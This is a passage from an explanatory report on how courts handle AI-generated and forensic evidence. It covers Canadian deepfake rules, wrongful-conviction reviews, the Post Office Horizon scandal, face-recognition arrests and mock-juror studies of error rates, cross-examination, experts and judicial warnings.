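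The treatment of prompts has no clear counterpart in the American draft. Lauwers gives the example of an employer who asks an AI to compare either a worker's productivity or *lack* of productivity with that of colleagues. The two questions could produce quite different answers from the same records. Prompts may reveal a lawyer's strategy, so the proposal does not force a party to hand them over, but a judge can refuse to admit the evidence without them. This is a good solution for chatbots, where the wording of the question can matter as much as the accuracy of the program.

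Under Ontario's draft, AI material that a party has not disclosed, including deepfakes, is presumed inadmissible. The presumption applies only after the court has found that the material is undisclosed AI content, so it does not help a judge make that finding. It is a stronger deterrent than Rule 901(c), which would let a party try to prove that a suspicious item is authentic. It could also be too strict if judges applied it to small, harmless uses of AI, such as reducing noise in a recording. The committee has sent its proposals to the province's attorney general, and Lauwers expected revised wording in November 2026.

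Criminal courts in Canada have to rely on existing evidence law. Mach (2026) reports in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* that lawyers expect both more deepfakes and more accusations that real evidence is fake. In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, published guidance on digital evidence. It includes checklists for evidence that a party admits is AI-generated and for evidence that someone only suspects is AI-generated (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*).

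The guidance does not bind judges or change the law. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, a lawyer's summary, describes its advice on the liar's dividend, which is that a judge should decide from the rest of the evidence, neither accepting that a recording is fake merely because the technology exists nor dismissing the claim out of hand. It cites *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which the defence alleged that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. According to the International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI*, Justice Brock Jones accepted without formal proof that deepfakes had become widespread, but rejected the claim because nothing in the case supported it.

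## What do reviews of wrongful convictions reveal?

The draft rules on AI evidence depend on judges and opposing lawyers to notice unreliable findings. But in most of the wrongful conviction trials that researchers have studied, flawed forensic testimony went unchallenged, and DNA tests exposed it years later.

### Invalid testimony in 137 trials

Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, read the transcripts of 137 trials in which forensic analysts testified for the prosecution and DNA tests later cleared the defendant. In 82 of the trials (60%), they found invalid testimony, meaning testimony that misstated the data or had no data behind it. It came from 72 analysts in 25 states, so a few rogue experts cannot explain it.

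Gary Dotson's 1979 rape trial in Illinois is a typical example. An analyst told the jury that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, which 11% of white people share. The analyst did not say that the victim also had type B blood. Her own fluids could have produced the result, so any man could have left the semen. The testimony implied a likelihood ratio of about 9, when the correct ratio was 1. Dotson's accuser later said that she had made up the rape, and in 1989 he became the first American cleared by DNA testing after a conviction.

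In Perry Mitchell's case, the analyst found blood characteristics in the semen that 35% of people have. The analyst halved this figure to 17.5%, apparently to leave out women, although 35% of men have them too. Halving the figure doubled the apparent likelihood ratio from 2.9 to 5.7.

The blood-typing figures were at least based on large databases, but nobody had measured how common particular hair features were. Even so, an analyst in Timothy Durham's case testified that hair of Durham's reddish-yellow colour appeared in about 5% of the population.

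Neufeld co-directs the Innocence Project, which represents prisoners seeking DNA tests, and he and Garrett had both worked for some of the people in the sample. The students who checked their judgements could also see how the two had classified each trial. But Garrett and Neufeld published the transcripts, so anyone can check the classifications.

### Errors in the method, the analysis, the testimony and the lawyering

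The National Institute of Justice's *The Impact of False or Misleading Forensic Evidence on Wrongful Convictions* (2023) summarises a larger study, in which the research consultant John Morgan looked for sources of error in 732 cases from the National Registry of Exonerations, a database of Americans cleared after a conviction. Morgan found an error connected with 891 of the 1,391 forensic examinations in these cases. He sorted the errors into five types: misleading laboratory reports, wrong matches or classifications, misleading testimony, mistakes by lawyers or judges, and evidence that police mishandled or never tested.

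The table compares his results with Garrett and Neufeld's. The samples overlap, so they are not independent.

| Type of evidence | Trials with invalid testimony (Garrett and Neufeld) | Examinations with any error (Morgan) | Examinations with a wrong match or classification (Morgan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood typing | 57 of 100 | 68% | 26% |
| Hair comparison | 25 of 65 | 59% | 20% |
| Bite marks | 4 of 6 | 77% | 73% |
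| Fingerprints | 1 of 13 | 46% | 18% |
| DNA | 3 of 11 | 64% | 14% |

The errors in bite-mark comparison came mainly from the method itself. Nearly three-quarters of the examinations reached a wrong conclusion, and nobody has shown that more careful examiners would do much better.

Individual analysts also made mistakes. Arnold Melnikoff, who ran Montana's state crime laboratory, testified that hairs from a crime scene were indistinguishable from Jimmy Ray Bromgard's. The FBI re-examined the hairs after Bromgard's exoneration and found them dissimilar to his. Morgan traced almost all the fingerprint errors to fraud or to uncertified examiners who broke basic rules.

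Wrong matches were a minority of the errors in blood typing and hair comparison. Dotson's analyst identified the blood type correctly but misled the jury about what it meant. A laboratory can prevent such errors only if someone checks its analysts' testimony as well as their lab work.

Garrett and Neufeld also found 12 trials in which all the forensic testimony was valid but the prosecutor exaggerated it in closing arguments. At Drew Whitley's murder trial in Pennsylvania, the analyst agreed with the judge that she could not say some hair fragments were Whitley's, but the prosecutor told the jury that the analyst had "no doubt" they were. When the defence asked for a mistrial, the judge told jurors to rely on their own memory of the analyst's testimony.

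Morgan's figures for illegal drugs are the most relevant to AI. He counted 130 errors, 129 from the quick test kits that police use on the street and one from a laboratory. Police are supposed to use these kits as a preliminary test, much as they are supposed to treat a face-recognition match as a lead. The errors led to convictions when nobody confirmed the results.

### The FBI's review of hair testimony

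After courts cleared three men whom FBI hair examiners had helped to convict, the bureau agreed to review its old cases with the Justice Department, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) announced the first results. Examiners' testimony had linked the defendant to the crime in 268 trials, and it included erroneous statements in 257 of those trials (96%). Of the bureau's 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in testimony or written reports. The defendant received a death sentence in 35 of the trials, and the review found errors in 33 of those. States had already executed nine of these defendants.

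The 96% figure is the share of cases in which examiners exaggerated what hair comparison can prove, not the share in which they matched a hair to the wrong person. Some examiners claimed that a hair came from one particular person, some gave a probability without data, and others cited the thousands of hairs they had examined as proof of their accuracy. The hair may still have been the defendant's, and most of the 257 defendants have not been exonerated.

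*Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2018 the FBI had found errors in 450 of 484 transcripts of examiners' testimony (93%), but in only half of 1,729 written reports. Cole and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that examiners wanted to help win the trial. In Emerson Stevens's case, a former FBI examiner wrote that a hair could have come from the victim, then told the jury that it had "a unique pattern". But testimony is also longer than a report, which gives examiners more chances to make a mistake, and the reports and transcripts mostly come from different cases.

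The FBI had trained hundreds of state and local examiners, so Cole and colleagues expected to find similar exaggeration outside the bureau. They studied 99 exonerations in which a state or local examiner had used hair to link the defendant to the crime. Only 39% involved erroneous testimony by the FBI's standard. In the other 61%, the examiner used cautious phrases such as "consistent with", and the jury still convicted an innocent person. At Steven Avery's 1985 trial in Wisconsin, the analyst said only that it was "not impossible" that a hair on his shirt came from the victim.

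Cole and colleagues conclude that cautious testimony may be as dangerous as exaggerated testimony. The bite-mark experiment fits this conclusion, but the exonerations are weaker support for it, because most of these defendants also faced other evidence and cautious testimony may have led juries in other cases to acquit.

### How often the defence fought back

The defence called its own forensic expert in only 19 of the 137 trials that Garrett and Neufeld reviewed. All 19 experts gave valid testimony, and they often pointed out the prosecution's mistakes. In West Virginia, Gerald Davis's expert, who was paid $100, testified that the semen was certainly not Davis's, but the jury still convicted Davis. Courts often refuse to pay for an expert when the defendant cannot afford one.

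Defence lawyers rarely questioned analysts effectively about invalid testimony, and sometimes said nothing about the science in their closing arguments. Cole and colleagues found that many lawyers did get a hair examiner to admit that other people could have similar hair. Prosecutors could weaken the effect of that admission with another question. At Michael Blair's 1994 murder trial in Texas, the examiner conceded that hair cannot identify one person. The prosecutor then asked whether a hair was either Blair's or that of someone with the "exact same characteristics". The examiner agreed, but nobody told the jury how many people might share those characteristics.

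Judges seldom stepped in. When Glen Woodall's lawyer objected to a statistic that the analyst had wrongly halved, the judge left the dispute to the jury. Appeals rarely helped either. Few of the first 200 people cleared by DNA had challenged the forensic evidence after their convictions, and only six won on that ground. Cross-examination rarely exposed doubtful evidence in these trials, although courts usually defend admitting such evidence on the ground that cross-examination will expose it.

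### Why exonerations cannot give an error rate

All 130 drug tests in Morgan's sample were wrong because of how the cases were selected. He studied people who had been cleared, in cases that the registry had already linked to false or misleading forensic evidence. Because of similar selection, neither his figure of 891 errors in 1,391 examinations nor Garrett and Neufeld's 60% is an estimate of how often forensic evidence fails in ordinary trials.

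Many wrongful convictions also never lead to an exoneration. Of the 137 defendants Garrett and Neufeld studied, 128 had been convicted of crimes involving sexual assault, because the attacker often leaves DNA that a laboratory can test decades later. Robbers usually don't, so if a jury convicts someone of robbery because of a false face match or a wrong phone location, there may be nothing to test. A small number of known wrongful convictions based on AI would therefore be poor evidence that AI rarely causes them.

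Exonerations also cannot show that bad testimony caused a conviction, because that would require a comparison with trials that ended differently. Texas audited hair testimony in 58 convictions that did not end in exoneration, and 43% included erroneous statements, close to the 39% in the state and local exonerations. The similar rates might mean that such statements made little difference, or that they helped to convict guilty and innocent people equally. Settling this would require transcripts from acquittals, which nobody has collected. Garrett and Neufeld do not claim that the testimony caused the convictions.

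The reviews are better evidence about safeguards. They show that an error as basic as the one in Dotson's case can go undetected despite a defence lawyer, cross-examination, a judge and an appeal.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

The closest precedent for misplaced trust in AI evidence is the British Post Office's reliance on Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. The Post Office began installing it in thousands of local branches in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches and had to cover any losses. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office often accused the sub-postmaster of theft or false accounting. It brought most of the prosecutions itself, so the supposed victim was also the investigator and the prosecutor. More than 900 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted between 1999 and 2015, according to the computing institute BCS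 (2025).

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that bugs in a later version of Horizon sometimes created "illusory" gains and losses, and that some employees of Fujitsu and the Post Office knew this. According to The Independent, he found that for the original version, the Post Office had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

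Even a rare bug can cause many false accusations in a system of this size. Suppose a network has 12,000 branches that each balance their accounts monthly, and a bug creates a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. That would produce about 14 false shortfalls a year, or 230 over 16 years. The system would be right 99.99% of the time, but investigators look only at the branches with shortfalls. To judge whether a shortfall came from theft or a bug, a jury would need to know how often sub-postmasters steal as well as how often the software fails.

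Defendants could not show how often Horizon failed, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records. Unlike most of the American defendants, Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, had her own expert, but he could not get all the Horizon data he asked for. In 2010 a jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Many others pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge, so no jury weighed the evidence against them.

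A lawsuit by 555 sub-postmasters against the Post Office exposed the problem. They obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted handing over. In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. In 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions. It criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and for treating defendants as if they had to prove that no money was missing.

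The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 quashed hundreds of the remaining convictions at once. This spared people years of separate appeals, but it probably also cleared some who had stolen, so the number of quashed convictions is not an exact count of Horizon's errors. Flinders (2026) reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that in June 2026 people were still contesting convictions linked to Capture, another Post Office system.

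### The English presumption that computers work

A change in English law made these prosecutions easier. A 1984 law had required anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

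According to the Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence* (2025), a defendant can overcome the presumption that software was working just by showing that it *may* not have been. The prosecution then has to prove that it was. But a sub-postmaster needed the error logs to raise that doubt, and the prosecutor had no reason to hand them over unless somebody raised it. The rule therefore works best for defendants whose prosecutors are honest about faults, although those defendants need it least.

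The presumption that computers operate correctly also suits AI badly. A face-recognition program that works as designed will still make some false matches, so proof that it was "operating correctly" doesn't show that a match is right. Probable Futures, a group of academics who responded to the ministry, called the presumption outdated partly because police and courts now use systems whose outputs are only probabilities.

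The ministry began consulting on reform in January 2025. It wants any change to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not data that a device merely records. This distinction sensibly avoids a dispute over every text message, but it would be hard to apply to Horizon, which recorded each sale and then calculated the shortfall from those records. If a bug corrupted the records, a prosecutor could argue that the disputed part was only recorded data and so not covered.

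The government also worries that criminal cases would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, according to National Technology's *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*. Computer Weekly reports that Stephen Mason, a former lawyer and longtime campaigner for reform, wants a code of practice that experts would update regularly, while the judge in the Horizon case sees no simple replacement for the current rules.

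The consultation closed in April 2025. In September 2026 the government's web page for it still showed no outcome, and the presumption remains in force. Changing the presumption would help a defendant who doubts a program, but would not force a company to disclose a bug that only its own engineers know about.

### Wrongful arrests after face searches

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face-recognition search had linked a blurred security image to his driving licence photograph. Officers showed a line-up containing the photograph to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the same security footage. Police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

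The contractor's choice relied on the same footage as the first piece of evidence, though it looked like separate evidence. The flaw in Porcha Woodruff's case was less obvious because the victim had seen the robber in person, but the program had still selected Woodruff's face.

An eyewitness identification is weaker evidence when a program has chosen the suspect because he looks like the culprit. Suppose a witness views six photographs, none of them of the culprit, and picks somebody 60% of the time. If all six people look equally like the culprit, the witness will pick the innocent suspect 10% of the time. If a program chose the suspect for his resemblance, the figure might be 30%. If the witness would pick the real culprit half the time, picking the suspect has a likelihood ratio of 5 in the fair line-up but only 1.7 in the line-up with the lookalike.

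In the earlier example of a search through 10 million faces, each candidate had about a 5% chance of being the right person. An eyewitness identification from the fair line-up would raise that chance to about 20%, and one from the line-up with the lookalike would raise it to about 8%. Either way, police would probably have the wrong person despite having both a match and an eyewitness.

The known cases are also a selected sample. Woodruff could point to her pregnancy, but someone without such an obvious defence might plead guilty without ever learning that police had used a face search. Lawyers and reporters have documented only a small number of wrongful arrests, and nobody can work out an error rate from them.

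Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Its police may no longer arrest someone because of a face match alone, or because a witness picked that person from a line-up that followed directly from the match. They first need independent evidence, such as proof that the person was near the scene. If officers had followed that rule earlier, they probably would not have arrested Williams or Woodruff.

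## Which courtroom safeguards change how jurors weigh evidence?

Detroit's rule applies before trial and bars officers from arresting someone on a face match alone. If a weak match still reaches a jury, jurors depend on what they hear about it in court, which may include an error rate, an expert's admission that the method can fail, cross-examination, an opposing expert, cautious wording or a warning from the judge. Psychologists have tested all of these on mock jurors.

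Nearly all the experiments concerned human examiners or eyewitnesses, so their results apply to AI only by inference. Many also tested evidence of only one strength, so they cannot show whether jurors learned to tell strong evidence from weak.

### Error rates

Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, also tested the effect of telling jurors about error rates. Participants read about a convenience-store robbery in which one piece of evidence, either a fingerprint or a voice comparison, linked the defendant to the crime. The examiner either declared an identification or gave a likelihood ratio, and the judge's instructions either included error rates or did not.

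According to CSAFE, a forensic-statistics research centre at Iowa State University, people who heard about error rates were less likely to convict when an examiner had identified the defendant's fingerprint. Hearing about them did not lower guilty votes when the examiner gave a likelihood ratio, or when the evidence was a voice comparison.

People already trusted voice comparison much less, so hearing that it sometimes fails may have told them little. The result for likelihood ratios is more worrying. A ratio usually accounts for the chance of a coincidental match but not for the examiner's mistakes, so participants should still have given it less weight after learning the error rate. They may have assumed that the ratio already covered every kind of error.

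The experiment compared hearing about error rates with not hearing about them, so it cannot show whether jurors are sensitive to the size of the rate. For example, they might react the same way to 1 error in 100 as to 1 in 10,000.

An error rate could even mislead jurors about a face search. In the earlier example, a search of 10 million faces returned about ten wrong candidates, although its error rate of one in a million sounds reassuring. Jurors might find it easier to use the number of innocent people that a search of that size typically returns, though this would need testing too.

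### An examiner's test results

Jurors may care more about the person who used a method than about the method. A laboratory can measure an examiner's accuracy with blind proficiency tests, in which managers slip test cases with known answers into the examiner's ordinary work. *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence* (Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett, 2020) reports two experiments on how jurors use the results, with 1,398 and 1,420 people chosen to resemble the US population.

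Participants read a trial transcript in which the main evidence was a bite mark on the victim's arm or a fingerprint on the robber's gun. Depending on the version, the examiner had made no mistakes on tests in the past year, had made six, claimed to be highly proficient without offering proof, or did not mention proficiency.

In both experiments, testimony from the examiner with six mistakes led to fewer convictions than testimony from any of the others, including the one who offered no proof of skill. A perfect record led to more convictions than offering no proof in the second experiment, but not in the first. This makes sense if jurors assume that examiners are good at their job until they learn otherwise, as Mitchell and Garrett found in 2019. If so, an examiner with a bad record does best not to disclose it, and CSAFE notes that laboratories could gain an advantage by disclosing only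 good scores.

The examiner's record influenced jurors, but the effect was limited. Even when the examiner had made six mistakes, 65% of participants in the first experiment and 71% in the second voted to convict. Whether those rates are too high depends partly on how many tests the examiner had done.

Participants thought less of the examiner who performed poorly, but no less of bite-mark or fingerprint comparison in general. Continuing to trust the method is reasonable when the fault lies with one person, but it would be a mistake with software. If a program fails on blurred images in one city, the same version will probably fail on similar images in another, whoever runs it. A vendor may also face no consequences for an unsupported claim of accuracy. Cybercheck's founder made such a claim to a jury, and the defence did not challenge it.

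### Admitting that a method can fail

In one of Schweitzer's experiments with filmed trials, which Martin and Moore describe, the forensic expert conceded that the analysis might include errors. The concession lowered the value of bite-mark evidence but made fingerprint analysis seem more credible. Schweitzer suspected that jurors had more faith in fingerprints before the trial. If so, they may have taken the fingerprint examiner's admission as a sign of honesty and the bite-mark examiner's as confirmation of their doubts.

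Both changes were arguably in the right direction, since PCAST found enough scientific support for fingerprint comparison and too little for bite marks. But if Schweitzer is right, jurors were relying on each method's reputation, which happened to match the science. A new AI program may have a better reputation than its accuracy justifies. Jurors who unlock their phones with their faces might take "no system is perfect" as a sign of candour, even if police had run a facial recognition search with a poor image and a loose threshold.

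General remarks about limits can also have no visible effect, as with the developer's testimony in Rogers and Vanderplas's bullet-matching study. A concession about the particular finding is harder to misread, and in Garrett and Mitchell's fingerprint study one greatly reduced the weight given to the match. An analyst presenting a face match could similarly concede that the program would have returned a lookalike even if the culprit had not been in the gallery.

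### Cross-examination

Courts usually rely on cross-examination to expose weak expert evidence, but experiments have had mixed results on whether it works. In *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020) gave 1,260 people a summary of a criminal case. Depending on the version, a firearm examiner reported a match, reported an inconclusive result, or said he could not exclude the defendant's gun. Some participants also read a cross-examination of the examiner. According to CSAFE, the cross-examination did not help participants consistently discount his conclusions.

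Shooter, Scanlon and Cooper (2025), in *Juror Certainty about Firearm Evidence*, found that cross-examination about criticisms of firearms evidence made potential jurors less certain of the examiner's statements. The jurors' certainty did not recover when the prosecution replied that courts routinely admit such evidence. But the study had only 114 participants, who rated their certainty and did not have to reach a verdict.

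The effect of cross-examination seems to depend on the subject of the questions. In *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science* (2019), mock jurors found a bite-mark expert less credible, and convicted less often, when he admitted that his interpretation was subjective or that he had seen irrelevant information that could have biased him. The findings suggest that experts can protect their credibility by arranging not to see such information. This reaction from jurors is useful because it favors experts who follow better procedures.

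*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) provides the best evidence that cross-examination can make jurors more discerning. In the study, 192 students in 32 six-person juries listened to a recorded civil trial about a man who blamed his colon cancer on chemicals at work. One side's expert relied on a sound study of rats, while the other side's relied on a study with no control group, unrealistic doses and no peer review.

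Every jury heard lawyers attack both experts over their credentials, fees and history of testifying. Half the juries also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study. Students rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after they deliberated.

| Cross-examination of the weaker expert | Time of rating | Expert with the sound study | Expert with the flawed study |
|---|---|---|---|
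| Credentials and fees only | Before deliberation | 4.64 | 4.88 |
| Credentials and fees only | After deliberation | 4.76 | 4.36 |
| Credentials, fees and flaws in the study | Before deliberation | 4.52 | 4.45 |
| Credentials, fees and flaws in the study | After deliberation | 5.07 | 3.52 |

Hearing about the flaws made little difference to these ratings at first. After deliberation, the gap between the experts' ratings was 1.55 points in juries that had heard about the flaws and 0.40 in the others. Jurors who knew about the flaws came to trust the good expert more and the bad one less. Experiments in which people answer alone, like the firearms study, may therefore underestimate the effect of cross-examination.

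Even so, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that fitted the sound study. Students who favoured that verdict were more likely to win over their group when more of their comments were about the experts' credentials and fees, so good scientific arguments were not the only influence. The flaws were also easier to explain than most problems with software, since a missing control group can be described in one sentence.

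### Questions for a witness who doesn't understand the system

A police officer who ran a face search usually cannot explain how the program compares faces, and a lawyer who asks will probably learn nothing. But the officer can answer questions about how police used it:

- how many faces the gallery held, and what threshold the officer set, if any
- how clear the photograph was, and whether anyone edited it first
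- how many other candidates the program returned, and with what scores
- whether the person who reviewed the candidates had seen their criminal records

Asking these questions requires no knowledge of software, and the answers affect how much weight the match deserves. The question about criminal records is similar to the one about irrelevant information that damaged the bite-mark expert.

An officer's answers to a lawyer's questions would help only if jurors knew why they mattered. In the experiment by Salerno and colleagues, the lawyer identified what was wrong with the study. A lawyer questioning an officer might need published test results or another witness to show that a blurred image makes false matches more likely. If the finding comes with only a certificate, the defence has nobody to question and has to rely on test results or its own expert.

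### Opposing experts

Hiring another expert is the most reliable way to reduce the weight of forensic testimony. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, tested it on 1,716 adults eligible for jury service, using a robbery trial with fingerprint evidence. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025) gives the results. Without any fingerprint evidence, 24% of participants voted to convict. With only the prosecution's expert, 76% did. The defence expert then replied in one of three ways:

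- fingerprint comparison in general is subjective and can go wrong (58% convicted)
- the defence expert's own comparison was inconclusive because the print was poor (38%)
- the defence expert's own comparison ruled the defendant out (32%)

General criticism of the method removed about a third of the effect of the fingerprint evidence, and a contrary result removed most of it. Jurors' values also mattered. After the inconclusive reply, people who thought false acquittals were worse than false convictions put the chance of guilt at 69% on average, against 55% for those who thought the opposite. The gap almost disappeared when the defence expert ruled the defendant out.

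In *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony*, Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich found that most participants would convict on an examiner's unchallenged testimony, but guilty verdicts fell significantly when the defence called an expert. In another mock trial, which used invalid testimony about hair, a defence expert led more of the 155 participants to acquit, while the judge's instructions had no effect.

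These findings don't show that jurors recognised bad evidence. When researchers varied the quality of a defence expert's research in a written mock trial and let the prosecution reply with its own expert, jurors became sceptical of all the expert testimony, whether the research was good or bad. They also convicted more often. Together, the experiments suggest that an opposing expert weakens the side whose expert testified first, which helps the defence when the prosecution relies on the science and hurts it when the defence does.

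Research on experts who explain the weaknesses of eyewitness memory has found a similar pattern. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a summary of 12 studies from before 1995, ten of which found that such testimony made jurors more sceptical. Eight of the studies could also test whether it made jurors more sensitive to the quality of the eyewitness evidence, and only two found that it did.

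Treating two disagreeing experts as a draw is right when they are equally accurate, but it discards useful evidence when they are not. Suppose a program makes 1 false match in 10,000, which gives its match a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. A defence examiner then rules the defendant out. If that examiner wrongly rules out the true source 5% of the time and correctly rules out other people 95% of the time, the exclusion divides the odds that the defendant is the source by 19. If the program's and examiner's errors are independent, the two findings together still have a likelihood ratio of about 526, which jurors who called it a draw would treat as 1.

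For AI evidence, an expert who reruns the face comparison on a second program would probably persuade jurors more than one who criticises face recognition in general. But the general critic would cost less, because one expert could study a widely used program and testify about it in many trials. Either expert would need access to the software or to independent tests of it.

### Limits on what an expert may say

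Judges who doubt a method often let the expert testify but restrict the wording. In the other firearms experiment by Garrett and colleagues, 1,420 people each read one of seven versions of the examiner's conclusion. Declaring a match tripled the rate of guilty verdicts compared with an inconclusive result, whether or not the examiner added a phrase such as "a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty". Only the statement that the examiner could not exclude the defendant's gun had a smaller effect, but it still doubled the rate.

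Maryland's highest court allows examiners to call marks "consistent" with a particular gun. Garrett, Scurich and Faigman (2025) tested that phrase in *Ineffectiveness of the "Consistent with" Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony*. In one of their experiments, as quoted in Stetson University's *Words Count* (2025), 47.3% of participants voted guilty when the examiner identified the gun, 47.6% when the examiner called the marks "consistent with" it, and 32.7% when the examiner could not exclude it.

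In July 2025, an Illinois judge relied on this research in *State v. Kimberley* to bar the examiner's opinion about the gun, allowing only evidence that the cartridge cases were all .40 calibre. Other courts have overestimated the effect of wording. The highest court in Massachusetts advised examiners in 2011 to avoid phrases such as "practical impossibility", but that phrase had no significant effect in Garrett and Mitchell's fingerprint study.

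The phrase "cannot exclude" leads jurors to give good and bad findings alike less weight, so it does not help them tell good findings from bad ones. A judge could still make that distinction for them by requiring the phrase for poorly tested methods and allowing stronger language for others.

Police and vendors often describe a face-recognition result as a "possible match" or an "investigative lead". If jurors interpret these phrases the way they interpret "consistent with", they will treat the result as a match. Telling them that the program "could not rule out the defendant" would probably lead them to give the result less weight, but would greatly understate the strength of a result from a well-tested program set to a strict threshold.

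### Warnings from the judge

Researchers have tested judges' warnings about eyewitnesses on both strong and weak identifications, so the results can show whether a warning helps jurors tell the two apart or makes them doubt both. The table compares the share of mock jurors who voted guilty after a warning with the share among those who heard an ordinary instruction or none.

| Warning | Strong identification: before → after | Weak identification: before → after |
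|---|---|---|
| *Telfaire* instruction | 41% → 7% | 3% → 3% |
| New Jersey's *Henderson* instruction | 26% → 12% | 23% → 9% |
| 24-slide teaching aid | about 30% → 55% | about 30% → 16% |
| Helm's "training" direction | 72% → 73% | 41% → 24% |

The *Telfaire* instruction dates from the 1970s and became the most common American warning to jurors about eyewitnesses. It tells them to consider, for example, whether the witness had a good opportunity to see the offender. In one experiment, it nearly eliminated convictions based on strong identifications, so jurors no longer distinguished strong identifications from weak ones. Other tests of the instruction found no effect.

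New Jersey's judges wrote a much fuller instruction, which took effect in 2012 after the state supreme court's ruling in *State v. Henderson*. It explains how memory works and how police can influence a witness. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested it on 335 people who watched a 30-to-40-minute video of a murder trial.

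In the strong version, the officer running the photo line-up did not know who the suspect was, told the witness that the culprit might be absent, and showed eight photographs. In the weak version, the officer knew who the suspect was, gave no such warning, showed five photographs and encouraged the witness afterwards. Although the instruction covers these points, including that a line-up should have at least six people, it cut guilty votes by 14 percentage points in both versions. Most participants said they understood it.

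Papailiou and colleagues suggest several reasons. The instruction often leaves out how much a factor matters, so jurors may not know how much stress counts as "high". It took 15 minutes to read, compared with 5 for the ordinary instruction, and the length alone may have made the problem seem serious. Jurors may also have thought that the judge would not spend so long on mistaken witnesses unless this one was mistaken. In *Henderson Instructions*, a later experiment with 468 adults, the instruction changed people's views of the identification but not their verdicts, and again produced general scepticism.

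The two approaches that worked taught people before they saw the evidence. One was a slide presentation on what makes identifications reliable. In an experiment, 293 students read about a murder trial; some saw the slides first, and the others received standard instructions. The other approach comes from *Evaluating witness testimony* (Helm, 2021), in which 411 British adults read a case loosely based on that of Sam Hallam, who was wrongly convicted of murder. In the version with weak evidence, one witness named the defendant only after seeing him in the street the next day, and another only after hearing his name from the first witness. Eight memory experts who read this version all voted not guilty.

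A short warning from the judge did not change verdicts significantly. The training direction described research on false memories and gave examples of how information received after an event can alter what people remember. It reduced guilty votes only in the weak case. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because the difference between the direction's effects on the weak and strong cases narrowly missed statistical significance, and participants read a summary instead of sitting through a trial.

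In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, a judge's instruction about misinformation had no effect on mock jurors' memory errors or decisions. Only 6.5% mentioned the instruction when they summarised what the judge had told them, and 25% said they did not remember it when asked directly.

The note to draft Rule 707 warns that machine output can be wrong. This is closer to Helm's short warning than to her training direction, so it would probably do nothing, or lower trust in good and bad programs alike. The Cyberjustice Laboratory describes a longer model instruction that retired judge William Deino wrote with Microsoft's Copilot. Jurors would hear that training data, algorithms and bias may shape AI output, and that they should weigh its reliability. Maura Grossman told Thomson Reuters that overdone guidance could make jurors "question all evidence,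 even legitimate evidence".

A judge applying Helm's approach to a face match would give jurors examples before the witness testified. The judge could describe a program that matches sharp passport photographs almost perfectly but confuses strangers in blurred images, and explain why a search of millions of faces turns up lookalikes. Papailiou and colleagues also propose that judges read out only the warnings that fit the flaws in the case. They doubt that judges would always spot the flaws, but under Rule 707 the judge would already have examined how well the program performed in tests.

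### Could a language model help jurors?

Courts could give jurors an AI assistant with forensic knowledge instead of teaching them the science. The University of Reading's *AI shows promise in evaluating complex forensic evidence* (2025) describes a study by Francesco Pompedda, Pekka Santtila and colleagues, who gave language models the materials from the 2020 firearms experiments and reset the models' memory between trials. Models given forensic knowledge were more cautious than standard ones. The models rated guilt lower after cross-examination and, unlike human participants, never convicted on an inconclusive result. Santtila sees a promising role for such systems in legal decisions, and the university suggests that they could help jurors interpret forensic evidence.

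A model that lowers its estimate whenever a lawyer criticises the evidence could be discounting good and poor evidence alike, which would make it more cautious but not more accurate. To check, researchers would need to give it findings from both good and poor methods, with known error rates, and see whether its estimates followed those rates. Much would also depend on who chose the forensic knowledge, since prosecutors and defence lawyers disagree about what the research on firearms shows.

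In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell report that GPT-4, Claude and Gemini repeatedly failed to reproduce how real jurors interpret evidence in mock trials involving redacted confessions. That is a good reason not to use models to replace jurors or predict what they will do. It matters less for an assistant meant to correct jurors' reasoning. Newer models may do better in both roles.

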